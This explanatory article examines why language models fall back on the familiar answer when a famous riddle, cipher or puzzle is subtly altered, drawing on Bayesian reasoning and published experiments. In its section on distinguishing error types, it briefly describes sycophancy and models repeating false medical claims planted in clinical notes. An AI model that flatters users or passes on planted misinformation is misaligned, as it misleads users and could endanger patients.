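# Anomalous scenarios in training data and why language models default to the more common continuation

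## What an anomalous scenario is and what a language model predicts

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, in which some situations appear often and others rarely. When a user describes a rare situation, the model sometimes answers as if the user had described the common one. People often illustrate this with a riddle about a surgeon.

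In the riddle, a father and his son are in a car accident. The father dies, the son goes to the emergency room, and the surgeon there says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle is hard because many people picture a surgeon as a man. Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies of the riddle with 6,987 participants in total, and over 70% of those in the first study failed to find the answer.

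Stating outright that the surgeon is the boy's father removes the puzzle. Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave this version to several commercial models, and some still answered that the surgeon must be his mother, according to *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions*, a July 2025 press release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai. The release does not report how often this happened. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against attributing mental states to language models, describes the same error in other variants, including versions in which the parent who dies is the mother and versions that stress that the surgeon is male.

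Models can also fail on the altered riddle without answering "the mother". The programmer Simon Willison tried a version by Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, which begins with an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" and leaves out the car crash. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers. That answer is consistent with the surgeon's sex, but it solves a puzzle that Goodside had removed, since the text mentions no other father and a father calling a boy his son needs no explanation.

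### Next-token prediction

The software first splits the prompt into tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed list of strings, usually a whole word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, then computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so the network runs once for each token in the answer.

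Each of these figures is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. For two events A and B the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

and the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An added detail can change which continuation is most probable. Suppose that 1,000 documents contain the surgeon's exclamation followed by an answer, and that 950 of them answer "the mother". Given the exclamation alone, the probability of "the mother" is 0.95. Suppose also that two of the 1,000 documents say that the surgeon is the boy's father, and that both answer "the father". Given this fuller text, the probability of "the mother" is zero. A perfect predictor would take the added words into account, so next-token prediction does not by itself require the wrong answer.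 But two documents are very few, and many prompts have no matching documents at all. The network therefore has to estimate the probability from what it learned on other, more or less similar passages, and the estimate can be bad.

The output also depends on how the software picks each token. It commonly draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw is spread across tokens, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable one.

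### Pretraining, post-training and thinking mode

The weights get their values in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in passages from the training text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty over all the text, so a puzzle retold on thousands of web pages affects that average far more than a variant that appears on one page.

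McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a model to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression) continues to affect everything the model does later, including tasks that look nothing like prediction. They compare this to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and causes problems for people, who walk on two. In their view, a model doing arithmetic is best understood as a next-word predictor that someone is using for arithmetic.

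After pretraining, post-training turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of which response is better. More recently they have added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now fit what a helpful assistant would write. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis. They reasoned that pretraining is much longer and conjectured that it does more to form the model's basic character. This may be less true now than it was of the models of 2023, because developers have expanded post-training a great deal since then.

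Developers can also influence a trained model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's message. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It only adds text that the prediction depends on. In February 2025, the system prompt of Claude 3.7 included an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before continuing, "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant". Anthropic evidently meant this for altered riddles. The Claude 4 prompt that May no longer included the instruction. When Willison restored it to test Sonnet 4 on the surgeon riddle, the model still answered incorrectly until he had prodded it several more times.

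In thinking mode, a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, and the model conditions its answer on them. If the model has just written that the surgeon is the boy's father, "the father" should be a more probable answer than before. Results from models with and without thinking mode are therefore hard to compare directly, and researchers have to specify which they used.

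### Rare and inverted scenarios

An anomalous scenario is a situation that is rare in the training text, or a common one with a decisive detail reversed or removed.

Ciphers are a clear example of the rare kind. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 has long been used on the internet to hide spoilers and punchlines. Hardly anyone uses a shift of 12, though it is no harder to undo. McCoy and colleagues report that the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than the shift of 12. They also report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, correctly decoded a sentence about plans when it was written with a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

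The inverted kind starts from something famous. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Another original asks what has keys but cannot open locks (a piano), and its altered version asks what has keys and can open locks. The nine models tested, including several leading ones of early 2026, did markedly worse on the altered versions than on the originals, with thinking mode off throughout.

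Inverted scenarios also occur outside puzzles. Soffer's team adapted a well-known medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Mount Sinai reports that many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

The usual answer is the continuation that most often follows similar wording in the training text: "the mother" for the surgeon, the horse for the cowboy, and an appeal to override the parents for the transfusion. In a rare scenario, the usual answer can be less specific. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse was fluent English, which is what usually follows a request to decode something, but it was not the correct decoding. It was also not what the common cipher would yield, since shifting the coded text back by 13 places gives nonsense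 that begins with "Vdkk".

A default error is giving the usual answer when the details of the prompt call for a different one. Sometimes the usual answer is still valid for an altered version. A cowboy who leaves on Monday, for example, could still own a horse called Friday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but while scoring the responses they found that some other answers were logically sound. Their main figures count those answers as correct, and the gap between scores on the original and altered riddles appears with either scoring method. Claude's "two fathers" is a borderline case, because it differs from the usual answer to the surgeon riddle but is the same kind of answer, a hidden family relationship that resolves a contradiction. For the altered riddles, Fascendini and colleagues also recorded whether a model looked for a trick, in addition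 to whether it answered correctly.

### Telling a default error from other errors

Language models go wrong in many ways, and it usually takes a second observation to tell which one caused a particular wrong answer.

Errors caused by missing knowledge are the easiest to distinguish from default errors. A model whose training text ends in January cannot name a drug that regulators approved in March. For this reason, *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for patients and clinicians, warns of outdated advice on drug approvals and treatment guidelines. Adding the approval notice to the prompt should correct the error. In a default error, the prompt already contains the deciding fact. A model that has just answered "the mother" can often repeat, when asked, that the text calls the surgeon the father.

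Some cases lie between the two. The Claude 4 system prompt includes the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election, although the training data runs past that date. Willison suggests this is because models had learned for years from text rejecting Donald Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, and had become very good at denying it. If he is right, the sentence guards against a default error rather than filling a gap in the model's knowledge.

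A random slip occurs because the model picks its tokens partly by chance. A model might add up the same column of figures correctly nine times and incorrectly the tenth. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* (2026), which covers uses in healthcare, lists varying answers to identical prompts among the recurrent problems. Repeating the question helps distinguish slips from default errors. Fascendini and colleagues put each of their 60 items to each model ten times, in separate sessions, and looked at the direction of the errors as well as their number. Slips should produce a variety of wrong answers, while default errors repeat the same one. A default error may not appear on every attempt, though. If the model gives "the mother" a probability of 0.6, about four attempts in ten will produce something else. Repetition also helps little at a temperature of zero, because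 the model tends to repeat its answers, including any slips, so the tester has to vary the wording.

Invented facts, or hallucinations, are statements that sound plausible but correspond to nothing, such as a reference to a journal article that nobody wrote. A search for the article finds nothing, whereas a search for the usual answer finds it in many places, because it is the correct answer to a different question. Someone who saw only the altered prompt and the response might mistake the parents' refusal in the transfusion case for an invention, but anyone who knows the original case can see where it came from.

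Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, is the opposite of a default error, in which the model follows what it learned in training over what the prompt says. For example, a sycophantic model tells a user who is sure antibiotics cure colds that he is right, despite having learned otherwise. *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), a Mount Sinai release about a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, describes a related failure in which the models sometimes repeated false medical claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. The models again followed the prompt, though no user was asking for agreement. Reversing the opinion in the prompt can distinguish sycophancy from a default error, because only a sycophantic answer changes to match.

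Goodside's version of the surgeon riddle ends by asking how the situation is possible. This implies that there is something to explain, so a model might answer "two fathers" simply by going along with the question. One check is to ask instead how the surgeon is related to the boy, which removes the implication. If the model still answers "the mother", deference to the user cannot explain that answer.

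With these other explanations ruled out, we still have to explain the default error, in which a system gives an answer that its own input contradicts, even when the input is short and the contradiction is plain. People also disagree about what right and wrong answers to anomalous scenarios can establish about a model's ability to reason. One user quoted in *Deflating Deflationism* took the surgeon riddle as proof that "AI is still at the point of pure regurgitation". The paper urges caution, because people make similar mistakes when they too quickly associate a question with an answer they have learned, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason.

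## Why a text predictor leans towards the usual case

A prompt that differs from a famous riddle by one word may be a deliberate variation, in which the new word matters, or the original with a mistake in it. These two readings lead to different answers, so a system that predicts the next word has to weigh one against the other, whether or not anything inside it represents them separately. Bayes' rule gives the correct weights.

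### Prior odds and evidence

Let O stand for the original, A for the altered version and w for the changed word, and consider only texts that share the rest of the wording. The definition of conditional probability gives P(O | w) = P(w | O) × P(O) / P(w), and the same holds with A in place of O. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(w):

P(O | w) / P(A | w) = [P(O) / P(A)] × [P(w | O) / P(w | A)]

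The left side is the odds of the two readings given the changed word. The prior odds, P(O) / P(A), measure how much more common the original is than the altered version. The likelihood ratio, P(w | O) / P(w | A), compares how often the word would turn up in a copy of the original with how often it would turn up in an altered version.

In an invented example, 999 of 1,000 texts with a certain wording are the original and one is an altered version. The changed word appears in 1 of every 200 originals, because people misquote, and in half of the altered versions. The prior odds are 999 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. Their product is 9.99, so when the changed word appears, the odds are still about 10 to 1 in favour of the original, a probability of 91%.

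Counting leads to the same result. A million such texts would include 999,000 originals, of which 4,995 contain the changed word by mistake. They would also include 1,000 altered versions, of which 500 contain it on purpose. The word is a hundred times more common in altered versions, but there are so many more originals that the mistakes outnumber the deliberate changes by about ten to one.

A second cue that is 100 times more likely under the altered reading, such as a remark that fits the change but would look odd in the original, lowers the odds of the original to 999 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 to 10. Its probability drops to 9%.

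The answers a user sees depend on the temperature setting. If each reading leads to a different answer, a prompt with one cue produces the usual answer about nine times in ten with random draws, and every time at temperature zero. With the second cue, the model still gives the usual answer a probability of 9%, but never produces it at temperature zero. A gradual change in the probabilities can therefore look like a sudden change in the answer.

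The result in this example depends heavily on the rate of misquotation. If only 1 original in 20,000 contained the changed word, that word alone would lower the probability of the original to 9%. A network has to estimate this rate from few examples or none, and an estimate 100 times too high would put the probability back at 91%. If the word could never occur in the original, the likelihood ratio would be zero and the prior odds would not matter.

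### Log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(O | w) / P(A | w)] = log [P(O) / P(A)] + log [P(w | O) / P(w | A)]

In base 10, the prior log-odds in the worked example are 3. The changed word adds −2, which leaves 1, or odds of 10 to 1 for the original. The second cue adds another −2, which brings the total to −1, or 10 to 1 against the original. A total of 0 would mean even odds. Any number of cues can be added this way, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves for observations that arrive one after another.

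The deciban scale separates a model's starting point from its response to evidence. Ten decibans correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the scale to track models as they receive scientific evidence piece by piece. Every model's count starts at zero, so two models with quite different priors can move by the same amount.

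Cues add up in full only if they are independent of each other under each reading. A prompt that calls the surgeon the boy's father twice does not contain twice the evidence of a prompt that does so once, since a writer who made the slip once would probably repeat it. Something similar appears when models learn from examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this learning as prior log-odds plus evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) works out from a similar model how much context it takes to overcome an unfavourable prior:

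N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Here b is the prior log-odds of a hypothesis, which is negative if the model initially gives it a probability below one half. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α describes how quickly the evidence's growth slows down. With invented values of −3 for b and 0.1 for γ, the log-odds reach zero after 30 units of context if the evidence adds up in full (α = 0), but only after 900 if α is 0.5. Repetition alone may therefore be an inefficient way to correct a default error.

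### Why a stated rule leaves room for the prior

In some tasks the prior should have no effect. If a prompt gives a coded message and the shift that produced it, only one decoding is possible. The likelihood of the coded text is 1 for that decoding and 0 for every other, and zero multiplied by any prior is still zero. An ideal predictor would therefore decode the message using only the stated rule.

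McCoy and colleagues explain why a real network behaves differently. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

because P(input) is the same for every candidate. In a deterministic task the first factor should rule out all candidates but one. But a network only estimates it, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero, so several wrong outputs stay in the running. Among these, P(output) favours whichever makes the most ordinary text.

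One test sentence ends, oddly, with "a bridge of their owl". In a cipher with a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that the network estimates the letters "bjy" to be 100 times more likely if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". The network has then decoded the letters fairly well, but "own" is still 10 times more probable overall. "Owl" becomes the more probable word only if the letters favour it by more than 1,000 to 1.

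On this account, a prior effect can grow when the correct output is less probable, because the likelihood must then favor that output more strongly to outweigh the prior. It can also grow when the likelihood is noisier, which happens when the network has seen few examples of the task. In the extreme case, the likelihood hardly distinguishes one output from another, and the answer is close to a random draw from the prior.

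This analysis doesn't require a network to hold a prior and a likelihood as separate quantities, and McCoy and colleagues say in a footnote that they aren't claiming it does. They place their analysis at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the "computational level", which covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, but not how the system arrives at its output. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because researchers can use the departures from the ideal to identify what they still have to explain by other means.

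### The "Embers of Autoregression" experiments

McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this account. Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. They should also do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text, and when the input is. The effect of input probability should be weaker and less regular, because networks usually perform well on new inputs that resemble their training data.

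The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks at a temperature of zero. Most of the tasks have a short procedure that works equally well on any words, such as reversing a list. The prompts asked for the answer directly, without working, which made the scores lower than they might have been. But the researchers claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that any task is impossible. They estimated how common a task is by counting mentions in C4, a large public collection of web text, and used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable a sentence is.

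The sentence tasks used three sets of 100 sentences. The probable sentences came from the news site Global Voices, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The middle set had the same sentences with some words swapped for unlikely but grammatical ones, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The improbable set had the middle set's sentences with their words shuffled.

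GPT-4's results from 2023 include the following. The answer and input rows compare the most and least probable sets.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable version | Rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Putting English into Pig Latin with a common or a rare ending | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Computing (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Joining the first or the second letters of seven words | 76% | 3% |
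| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Answer | Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Turning Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its versions differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, and the common version's ending differs from the rare ones by a single letter.

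The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the formula next to it in the table has no such common use. GPT-4 might have done better on the temperature formula because the results are more familiar numbers, so the researchers also chose inputs that gave both formulas the same correct results. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the temperature formula and still 0% on the other. It also did better on the temperature formula when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, but part of that gain had nothing to do with temperature, because an uninformative opening sentence helped too.

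Two comparisons suggest that the task results are not due to difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. No sensible measure of difficulty ranks a shift of 2 above both 1 and 3, but shifts of 1 and 3 are much more common in web text. The second comparison is between alphabetical and numerical sorting. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in C4 than reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in one direction and 80% in the other, close to the equal accuracy that the frequency-based account predicts.

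Counting clearly shows how an answer's probability can affect accuracy. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted a list of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time and a list of 29 letters 17% of the time. The list of 30 is longer, but people write the number 30 more often than 29.

The experiment closest to an altered riddle used ordinary sentences with one word changed, like the one about the owl. The new word was grammatical but implausible, and differed from the old one by at most two letters. The researchers encoded these sentences by shifting each letter 13 places and asked both models to decode them. GPT-4 wrote "changed" in a sentence that should have said names "were chanted for security reasons". Both models restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. Low accuracy alone would not show this preference for the ordinary sentence, because a model that was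 just bad at ciphers could have made any kind of error.

When the shift was rarer, the answers had little to do with the input. For a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3 for a shift of 13. Many were well-known sayings, as we would expect if GPT-4 were drawing from its prior. One sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university came out as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

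Input probability mattered much less, as predicted. It had no significant effect on GPT-4's reversing, acronyms or translation into Pig Latin, and its effects on the counting tasks were small and went in both directions. Birthdays are the exception, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name and the model can only have learned it from the training data. Shifting letters by 13 twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, which makes it possible to compare the effects of input and output directly. GPT-4 performed the shift correctly for 51% of probable sentences when the English was the output, and for 21% when the English was the input.

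The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to other companies' models by adding Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models were better at joining first letters than second letters and at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse. Output probability had a significant effect in every case but two. Gemini 1.0 decoded no cipher text, so there was nothing to compare, and Claude 3 formed rare acronyms about as well as common ones. Claude 3 also decoded some rare cipher shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general procedure, though it still did best around the familiar shift of 13.

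These models are all several generations old, so their scores do not measure what current systems can do. The pattern of their errors is still useful.

### The frequency of a task, an answer and a whole text

An altered riddle is rare in a different sense from a cipher with a shift of 12. Naming a family relationship, the task in the altered surgeon riddle, is common, and the correct answer, "the father", is as ordinary a phrase as "the mother". Only the text as a whole is rare, since hardly anyone has written the riddle with the father as the surgeon. A tester who checked only how common the task and the answer are would have no reason to expect an error.

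The altered riddle causes default errors because it differs by only one word from an extremely common text, which produces the lopsided prior odds in the worked example. The rarity of the whole text is not enough to explain these errors, since almost any prompt longer than a few sentences is a text that nobody has written before, and models handle most of these without trouble. The same problem retold in a new setting, with no famous text so close to it, should therefore cause fewer default errors even though its text is just as rare.

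The relevant prior for such a riddle is the probability of an answer given the rest of the wording. McCoy and colleagues measured something simpler, the probability of the output as a free-standing sentence. Some of their results show the difference. GPT-4 was asked to decode "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" from a shift of 2, and it produced "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is far rarer than "decision", so the free-standing probability favors "decision". But the prompt was about ciphers, and "decryption" is less rare in that context.

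The researchers accept that an answer's probability regardless of context cannot explain these errors. A prior that depends on the surrounding text can, but it can also be made to fit any other answer. Each word of a prompt could count either as background that sets the prior or as evidence that should overcome it, and someone could decide which after seeing the answer. To test the account on riddles, a researcher has to fix the division beforehand, for instance by treating everything the two versions share as background and the changed words as evidence.

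### What would count against the account

The account leads to several testable predictions. Wrong answers should generally be more probable as text than the right answers they replace. Variants of a task that are equally common and equally complex should be equally hard. Adding evidence for the altered reading should make the usual answer less likely, and strong evidence should have a larger effect than weak evidence. If models that make plenty of errors showed none of these patterns, the account would be wrong. A model that solves both versions every time provides little evidence either way, because its likelihood estimates may be good enough to overcome any prior.

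The argument can also become circular if we infer a strong prior from an error and then use that prior to explain the error. Avoiding this requires measuring the prior separately. Counts in C4 are one way to do so, but they describe public web text, not the undisclosed text on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. They would also lead us to expect GPT-4 to do best with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4, but it did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents, since the shift of 13 appears mostly in forums and the other two in explanations of how ciphers work. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

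Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, measured the prior in the model itself. They told a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights to guess a decoded word before it had received the coded one, and recorded the probability it gave each candidate. When given the coded word, as in the ordinary task, the model could work out every letter of "infidel" correctly, one per line, and still answer "infield", which has the more common opening. Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge improved accuracy on some of the tasks, which would be hard to explain if the model were unable to do them. These results favour the account, although two of the four researchers, McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, had also worked on the original study.

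One way to measure a model's prior is to ask it about one quantity given another, over and over, feeding each answer into the next question until the answers settle into a stable pattern. This method assumes that the answers are random draws. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that under some conditions models give nearly the same answer each time, even at a temperature above zero, and that the method can then produce a "false prior".

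Other experiments put numbers on how models combine a prior with new evidence, and they do not support the idea that models follow Bayes' rule in general. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, first measured how probable a model made each answer to a problem, and then supplied an answer from outside, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). They describe the result as

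final log-odds = k × prior log-odds + evidence

where Bayes' rule requires k to be 1. In their arithmetic tests k lay between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models. The models let go of their own prior too easily, which is the reverse of what a default error suggests. In the worked example, a k of 0.4 would shrink the prior log-odds from 3 to 1.2, and the changed word alone would then be enough to tip the balance to the altered version.

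Both findings can be true, because Kawada and Kellis supplied a complete answer, whereas an altered riddle supplies only a detail from which the model has to work out the answer. They also found that k depends on the source, and was larger when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did. So models may not give their prior a fixed weight, and we can't tell from a default error alone whether the model gave too much weight to its prior or too little to the changed word.

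*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) finds a similar irregularity in how models weigh evidence. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, a summary of past observations had the effect of a few dozen observations written out one by one, whether the summary reported 8 observations or 64. Under Bayes' rule, the effect should depend on the amount of evidence, regardless of its form. The largest models tested, with up to 32 billion weights, were no closer to this ideal.

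*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports the least favourable result. Models saw examples of a hidden rule's inputs and outputs and had to produce the next output, and the researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian probabilities. Only 2.8% of the models' errors matched the answer that this calculation ranked first, while 41% were word-for-word copies of an output from one of the examples. A table of how often each output occurs, made without using the question at all, came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models.

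Copying is also a serious alternative explanation for answers to altered riddles. A model may write "the mother" because it recognises the surgeon riddle and reproduces the answer it has seen most often, or because it weighs the two readings with a bad estimate of how often people misquote. A tester could distinguish these explanations by adding cues one at a time and recording the log-odds of the two answers after each. If the model is weighing the readings, a cue should move the log-odds according to how strongly it favours the altered version, even if it changes only one word. If the model is copying, the log-odds should depend on how closely the prompt resembles the original, so a long but irrelevant change in wording should move them more than a short, decisive one.

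## Altered versions of famous puzzles

A famous puzzle usually circulates with its solution, so a model's training data may contain many copies of both. Changing one word or number can make the solution useless while leaving almost all of the text unchanged. Several research groups have collected such altered puzzles and measured how often models still give the usual answer. Some of their results also help establish whether memory of the original is the reason.

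### The chameleon puzzle

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about chameleons as its main example. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

They can't, and the standard proof uses an invariant, a quantity that no meeting can change. Let P be the number of purple chameleons and Y the number of yellow ones, and consider what each kind of meeting does to P + 2Y:

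- Purple meets yellow: P and Y each fall by 1, so P + 2Y falls by 3.
- Purple meets maroon: P falls by 1 and Y rises by 2, so P + 2Y rises by 3.
- Yellow meets maroon: P rises by 2 and Y falls by 1, so P + 2Y stays the same.

The remainder after dividing P + 2Y by 3 therefore never changes. At the start, P + 2Y is 13 + 30 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 1. P + 2Y would be 45 if all 45 chameleons were purple, 90 if they were all yellow, and 0 if they were all maroon. Each of these leaves a remainder of 0, so the chameleons can never all become the same color.

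The altered version can be solved without an invariant. It has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same number as yellow ones, so each purple chameleon can meet a different yellow one. These 15 meetings produce 30 more maroon chameleons, which makes all 47 on the island maroon.

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, used the invariant anyway. It calculated that P + 2Y starts at 45, with a remainder of 0. It then worked out the remainder for 47 purple chameleons (2), 47 yellow ones (1) and 47 maroon ones (0), and concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon. The conclusion is correct, but the argument doesn't support it. An invariant can prove that an outcome is impossible, which is all that the original puzzle requires, but it can't prove that one is possible. For example, three yellow chameleons have the same remainder as three maroon ones, but they will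 stay yellow because they have no other colour to meet. o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also used remainders and answered no. It incorrectly gave the remainder for 47 maroon chameleons as 1 instead of 2. With the correct remainder, its method would not have ruled out an all-maroon island. The mistake may have been a coincidence, or the familiar answer may have made it more likely, but we can't tell which from a single response.

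### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and edited each by hand to make the answer obvious. In a puzzle about 100 lockers, for instance, 100 people walk past and open or close certain doors, and 10 lockers are open at the end. In the altered version, the process stops after the second person, who closes every other door, so 50 are open. Four people graded the answers. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers. It also gives the number of solutions to the altered puzzles that contained assumptions or steps from the original, and how many of these were wrong and nearly identical to the original solution. Those two counts exclude o3 and DeepSeek R1 because they often returned only a final answer.

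| Model | Originals | Altered versions | Solutions with material from the original (of 97) | Wrong and nearly identical to the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 | 14 |
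| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 | 31 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 | 22 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | – | – |

Every model did worse on the easy versions. The drop was 13 percentage points for o3 and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (the paper's text gives smaller figures, which don't match its table). The solutions are better evidence of the cause than the drop in accuracy, which could have other explanations, such as clumsy wording in the edited puzzles. Depending on the model, between 73% and 91% of the wrong answers contained material from the original puzzle. GPT-4o solved 19 of the altered puzzles, but 13 of those solutions also included steps or assumptions from the original.

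Some answers to altered puzzles contradict the prompt so plainly that the error very likely comes from the original puzzle. In an old riddle, one duck has two ducks ahead of it, one has two behind it, and one is in the middle. The answer is three ducks in a row. The altered version puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so the answer is five ducks. o1 answered three, and explained that "the chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

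In another puzzle, four people with supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The altered version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then said that the four could not all cross at once and proposed five crossings. The model had already compared the load with the new limit, so neither missing knowledge nor careless reading explains the answer.

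Models sometimes draw their answer from a puzzle other than the one the researchers edited. One original asks how many socks a man must take from a drawer in the dark to be certain of a black pair. The altered version asks only for one sock for each foot, so two socks of any colour will do. o1 answered four, which is the solution to a different well-known puzzle that asks how many socks guarantee a matching pair when there are three colours. A model can apparently fall back on whichever familiar problem the text most resembles.

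The percentages in the table do not measure how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. Puzzle writers were told to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try a different edit if the models didn't, so an edit that every model handled well was unlikely to be included. The example in the instructions mentions a Gemini model, which may partly explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro has the largest drop. All the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

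### The same logic in new words

Malek and colleagues then tested whether the models could solve the easy problems when the text no longer resembled a famous puzzle. They chose 64 altered puzzles whose answer is a number or a category and had o1 and a Gemini model rewrite them in a new setting. In the context-shifted version of the chameleon puzzle, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans meet in pairs, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is still to pair off the two equal groups, here the Spurs and Arsenal fans, so that everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

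| Model | Original | Altered | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher on the context-shifted versions than on the altered ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that resemblance to the original causes errors, because the two versions have the same logic but different wording. It also suggests that the models were not just expecting a trick in anything that looks like a puzzle, since the version with football fans still reads like one.

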